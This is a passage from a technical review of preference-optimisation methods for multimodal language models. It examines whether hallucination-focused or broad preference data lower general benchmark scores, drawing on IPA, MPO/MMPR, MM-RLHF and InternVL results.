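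With the 8B model, DPO lowered the Chinese MMBench score by 3.2 points, above the threshold of about 2.1 for 1,292 questions, and the RealWorldQA score by 3.0, just under the threshold for that test. ACPO and IPO avoided the MMBench drop in different ways. IPO hardly changed the rewards, so the model stayed close to its starting point. ACPO changed them as much as DPO did but kept the rewards for chosen answers up, which one would expect to help if displacement caused the drop. However, each loss function has only one score per model size, and Huang and colleagues' significance test covers only hallucination benchmarks.

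On the Chinese MMBench, SimPO's score fell the most at 14B and β-DPO's fell the most at 8B. SimPO has no reference model, so its result fits the idea that a reference model protects general ability. β-DPO's result suggests that varying β is not protective in itself. This counts somewhat against DA-DPO, which borrows the idea of a variable β from β-DPO, although DA-DPO adjusts β for each pair and β-DPO adjusts it for each batch.

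Huang and colleagues sometimes overstate how much competing methods lower scores. They write that SimPO collapsed to 0.477 on the English part of OCRBench v2, but that is higher than the 14B base model's score of 0.456.

An ablation on the English MMBench also complicates their explanation. When a small constant replaced the length-based target, the penalty on the rejected answer weakened almost from the start, and the score fell from 83.0 to 80.8. Plain DPO, which never weakens the penalty, had matched the full method. For this model, weakening the penalty too early appears to have reduced general ability more than never weakening it.

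## Preference training on broader data and on newer models

Most of the experiments so far used preference pairs about mistakes in image descriptions. Developers of newer models also train on pairs about charts, documents, mathematics and general questions, and most of the general scores they report stay level or rise slightly. In the most direct comparison, on Qwen2-VL-7B, three hallucination datasets did little measurable harm and the largest drop on MMStar came from a broad dataset, so the newer models' scores do not prove that narrow data cause the losses.

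### Pairs that depend on whether an answer fulfils the instruction

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, argue that pairs built around hallucination teach a model little about the other qualities of a good answer. Their method, IPA, takes questions with reference answers from 15 public datasets, including GQA, TextVQA and sets on charts, documents and science. Separate copies of Qwen2-VL-7B then do most of the work:

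1. The first copy and several other models of up to 8 billion parameters answer each question. For some answers they see a blurred, noisy or resized image, which provokes different mistakes.
2. A second copy criticises each answer and rewrites it. A bare "Yes" to a question about a cat might become a sentence saying where in the picture the cat is.
3. A third copy checks all the answers. An answer passes if the reference answer follows from it, it leaves out no critical detail, it does not contradict the reference, and it follows the instruction.

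Answers that pass become chosen answers, and those that fail become rejected ones. Questions with no passing answer go through a second round with improved models, then a third in which the critic sees the reference answer. The three rounds produced 89,000 pairs.

The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on these pairs for one pass with plain DPO, then repeated the training with five other datasets under the same settings. RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and Topic-Overwrite target hallucination, while MMPR consists mainly of reasoning questions.

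| Training data | MMMU | MMStar | MM-Vet | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench | OCRBench | HallusionBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 1676.3 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| RLHF-V | 52.9 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 1682.0 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 50.2 | 3.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 53.8 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 1674.1 | 78.8 | 86.4 | 50.2 | 3.4 |
| Topic-Overwrite | 53.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 1682.0 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 50.3 | 3.5 |
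| VLFeedback | 53.7 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 1682.4 | 81.4 | 86.6 | 52.2 | 3.6 |
| MMPR | 54.3 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 1680.5 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 3.9 |
| IPA | 54.6 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 1687.4 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 54.3 | 3.7 |

IPA raised MMMU by 0.8 points, MMStar by 1.0, MM-Vet by 1.1, MME perception by 11.1 and LLaVA-Bench by 7.4. It also raised HallusionBench by 4.3. Each of the general gains is within sampling error, but all nine benchmarks in the study improved, and all nine also improved when the team trained the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same pairs. That consistency is fairly good evidence that this training caused no broad loss.

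The evidence that training on hallucination data lowers general benchmark scores is weaker. Wang, Liao and colleagues conclude that methods focused on hallucination improve one ability while weakening another, but only the MM-Vet scores show a clear pattern. Training on the three hallucination datasets lowered those scores by 2.7 to 4.9 points, which is within the sampling error of about 6.5. Training on VLFeedback and MMPR lowered them too. On MMStar, scores rose slightly with the hallucination datasets and fell by 2.2 points with MMPR, just under the threshold of 2.5.

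The hallucination datasets also barely reduced hallucination in this experiment. HallusionBench rose by at most 0.3 points, and MMHal-Bench scores fell slightly. These runs may have changed the model very little, in which case they can't show how a large reduction in hallucination would affect general benchmark scores. IPA had a further advantage because Qwen2-VL-7B generated many of its answers, whereas the other datasets contain mostly answers from other models. The released datasets range from a few thousand pairs to about three million, and the paper's main text does not mention matching their sizes.

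Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the full IPA data lowered its performance despite the data's breadth, although the paper gives no scores for that run. The team suspects that the model's 336-pixel image encoder cannot pick up details that the answers mention. After they removed samples with answers longer than 150 words, training raised MMMU by 1.1 points, MMStar by 0.9 and MM-Vet by 4.9. In the same comparison, training on VLFeedback raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by 3.6 points but lowered its POPE score by 10.0, so varied questions are not enough to prevent a loss.

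### Mixed preference optimization

*Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMPR, a dataset of preference pairs, and mixed preference optimization (MPO), a loss for training on them. About 2.5 million pairs come from questions with a checkable answer. InternVL2 models write several step-by-step solutions to each question, and each pair combines a solution that reaches the right answer with one that does not. Another 750,000 pairs come from questions without a checkable answer. For these, the model's full answer is the chosen response. The researchers create the rejected response by deleting the second half of that answer and having the model complete it without seeing the image.

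The team developed MPO because plain DPO on large preference datasets could leave models repeating themselves and unable to give reasonable explanations. MPO adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_g=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

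The weights $w$ balance the terms, and $\hat r$ is again β times the log-ratio. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ pushes the chosen answer's reward above δ and the rejected answer's below it. Its first half has the same form as mDPO's anchor, but δ is a running average of recent rewards instead of a fixed number, so the loss guards only weakly against displacement. With rewards of +1 and −1 and δ at 0, the quality loss is 0.63. If both answers become less likely, so that the rewards are −4 and −6 and δ has fallen to −5, the loss is still 0.63. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ does penalise this decline, because it is ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer.

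The researchers also fine-tuned InternVL2-8B on the chosen answers alone, to separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the rest of the method. Each cell below gives the score for direct answers, then the score when the model writes out its reasoning first. M3CoT tests reasoning across several subjects, and MathVista tests mathematics with images.

| Training | M3CoT | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE |
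|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 / 57.0 | 58.3 / 56.8 | 54.2 / 54.7 | 86.9 / 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 63.9 / 67.8 | 62.7 / 64.2 | 54.7 / 53.8 | 86.5 / 84.0 |
| MPO | 77.2 / 79.2 | 64.5 / 67.0 | 55.1 / 56.2 | 87.0 / 88.1 |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, fine-tuning alone produced 7.4 points of MPO's 10.2-point gain on MathVista, but only about half of its 22.2-point gain on M3CoT. The rest came from the rejected answers and the preference losses, whose effects this experiment cannot separate. MMPR also includes questions from M3CoT's training set, so training on similar questions explains part of the M3CoT gain. The MM-Vet changes are all within sampling error. The 8.7-point MathVista gain in the abstract compares the base model's direct answers with the trained model's reasoned ones. When both models get the same prompt, the gain is 6.2 points for direct answers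 and 10.2 points for reasoned ones.

A comparison of ten preference losses on M3CoT suggests why the generation loss matters. Models trained with plain DPO or its variants gained little or nothing from writing out their reasoning until the team added supervised training on the chosen answers. Losses that updated the reference model during training, or used no reference model, also did worse. IPA's test of MMPR used plain DPO, so the 2.2-point drop it found on MMStar may not apply to the full MPO recipe.

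Preference training on the broad data raised the average across 13 text-only tests from 62.1 to 63.0, but lowered the score on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, from 73.2 to 71.0. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also lowered the score, to 71.8, which suggests that much of the drop came from the answers themselves rather than the preference losses.

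### MM-RLHF and the role of stronger teachers

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relied on people instead of automatic checks. More than 50 annotators ranked answers to about 30,000 questions, producing over 120,000 preference pairs. The questions cover images, video and safety, in long-description, short-answer and multiple-choice formats. Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers to the image questions.

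Zhang, Yu and colleagues' training method raises β for pairs in which a separate reward model gives the two responses very different quality scores. They say this gives clear pairs more influence, but the effect reverses later in training, as it does with DA-DPO's similar weighting.

The team trained three models and ran all the evaluations itself. The last row is the only one in which lower is better.

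| Benchmark | InternVL2 (1B) | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, total | 1775 → 1815 | 1488 → 1510 | 1997 → 2025 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 54.70 → 67.89 | 45.80 → 46.40 | 80.49 → 80.67 |
| MMStar | 45.81 → 49.00 | 38.64 → 39.58 | 61.80 → 62.58 |
| VQAv2, subset | 72.25 → 71.84 | 74.60 → 74.68 | 79.98 → 80.28 |
| TextVQA | 69.85 → 72.12 | 65.87 → 66.60 | 75.99 → 76.05 |
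| RealWorldQA | 51.50 → 54.90 | 55.42 → 55.16 | 66.41 → 65.75 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 73.8 → 75.8 | 74.6 → 79.2 | 90.7 → 97.9 |
| Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | 38.67 → 37.00 | 42.67 → 42.33 | 44.00 → 41.67 |

General scores mostly held steady or rose. The same 7B model had lost 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench after DPO on BPO data, although a different team measured that loss. InternVL2's 13-point gain on MMBench probably doesn't reflect better vision, since its VQAv2 score fell slightly. The evaluation program may have been able to parse more of its answers after training.

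Both LLaVA-OneVision models' scores fell on all three tests of real-world images, by up to 1.4 points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that their data contain few very high-resolution images. Small losses on material the pairs do not cover would fit the theory of drift. But multi-image scores rose slightly in all three models, although the data had no dedicated multi-image questions.

The hyperparameter search may have inflated the general benchmark results. The team tried five weights for an added supervised loss and five learning rates, but does not say which benchmarks it used to choose among them. GPT-4o also wrote some of the training answers and judged LLaVA-Bench, so part of the gain there could come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to answers in its own style.

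Answers from stronger models may explain some of the improvement. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote eight answers to each question and a reward model ranked them, the gains were much smaller than with human-ranked answers from other models. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so there was no good answer to choose. But this experiment changed both the source of the answers and the way they were ranked, so the source alone may not explain the smaller gains.

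*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a stronger teacher is not always necessary. The team applied MPO to seven models of 1 to 78 billion parameters, using about 300,000 pairs with answers from the 8B, 38B and 78B versions. The average over seven reasoning tests rose by 0.5 points for the 1B model and by 4.1 for the 78B model, which had no larger model to learn from. The team attributes the gains mainly to the algorithm, because the MPO data were a subset of the supervised fine-tuning data. However, the fine-tuned models wrote new answers for MPO, so those answers can't have been in their earlier training data.

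### Preference stages in recent open models

The InternVL developers publish scores from before and after the preference stage only for reasoning tests. *InternVL3.5* (2025) applied MPO with about 200,000 pairs to eight models of 1 to 241 billion parameters, and the same seven-test average rose by 1.7 to 3.7 points. The score on MMMU, the closest of the seven to a general benchmark, rose by an average of 1.5 points across the InternVL3.5 models but did not change on average across the InternVL3 models. Neither report gives MMBench, GQA or TextVQA scores for the same model before and after MPO, so readers cannot tell from the final scores whether MPO lowered performance on those tests.

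Outside researchers could fill this gap by running general benchmarks on InternVL3.5 models from several stages of training, which *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested for hallucination.

Other developers also use broad data in this stage. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one pass of DPO on image-text and pure text data. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 580,000 samples for MPO, of which 90,000 are text-only and 10,000 target the model's weaknesses. For *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a Portuguese model, the developers drew pairs from their instruction-tuning mix to cover every type of task. They added safety examples and 100,000 samples from InternVL3.5's MPO data.

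Preference training is often only one step in a longer process. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) puts MPO before four rounds of reinforcement learning and labels answers by whether they are correct. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the model writes two new answers to each prompt during training, and a text-based reward model ranks them. The paper reports that this method produces better agreement with human preferences than training on stored pairs, but such agreement does not measure general ability. Some developers use no DPO stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning, while the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes only supervised training.

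### The share of hallucination pairs

A broad mix could protect general scores only because it contains fewer pairs about hallucination and so reduces hallucination less. MM-RLHF is consistent with this explanation, as it lowered the share of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's Object HalBench answers with an invented object by only 2.3 points. The model's MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of its answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54 per cent, so the judge must have scored the new answers higher for other reasons.

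Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on pairs aimed at hallucination, keeping RLAIF-V's questions and chosen answers but replacing the rejected answers with ones completed without the image. On Object HalBench, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 18.4 to 7.6 per cent. They report no Object HalBench result for the model trained on all of MMPR. On MMHal-Bench, the two versions scored almost the same, 3.6 with the hallucination pairs and 3.5 with the full mix, so the evidence for a trade-off is inconsistent.

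None of these studies varies the proportion of hallucination pairs while keeping everything else fixed. The closest experiments combine different kinds of hallucination pair, but do not add general or reasoning pairs. In *MIA-DPO* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 averaged 42.4 to 42.7 on five benchmarks after training on any one of three multi-image layouts, and 43.4 after training on all three. In *P²-DPO* (2026), which combines two types of pair about perception, removing either type raised the hallucination rate on AMBER from 29.27 per cent to at least 33.60 per cent.

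MMPR would be a convenient starting point for a direct test, because about 23 per cent of its pairs contrast an answer based on the image with one completed without it. Researchers could train copies of one base model on 20,000 pairs each, with the share of such pairs set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent and the same loss function and number of updates. If narrow data cause the drop in general benchmark scores, GQA and MMBench scores should fall as the share rises, even among models that hallucinate equally often.
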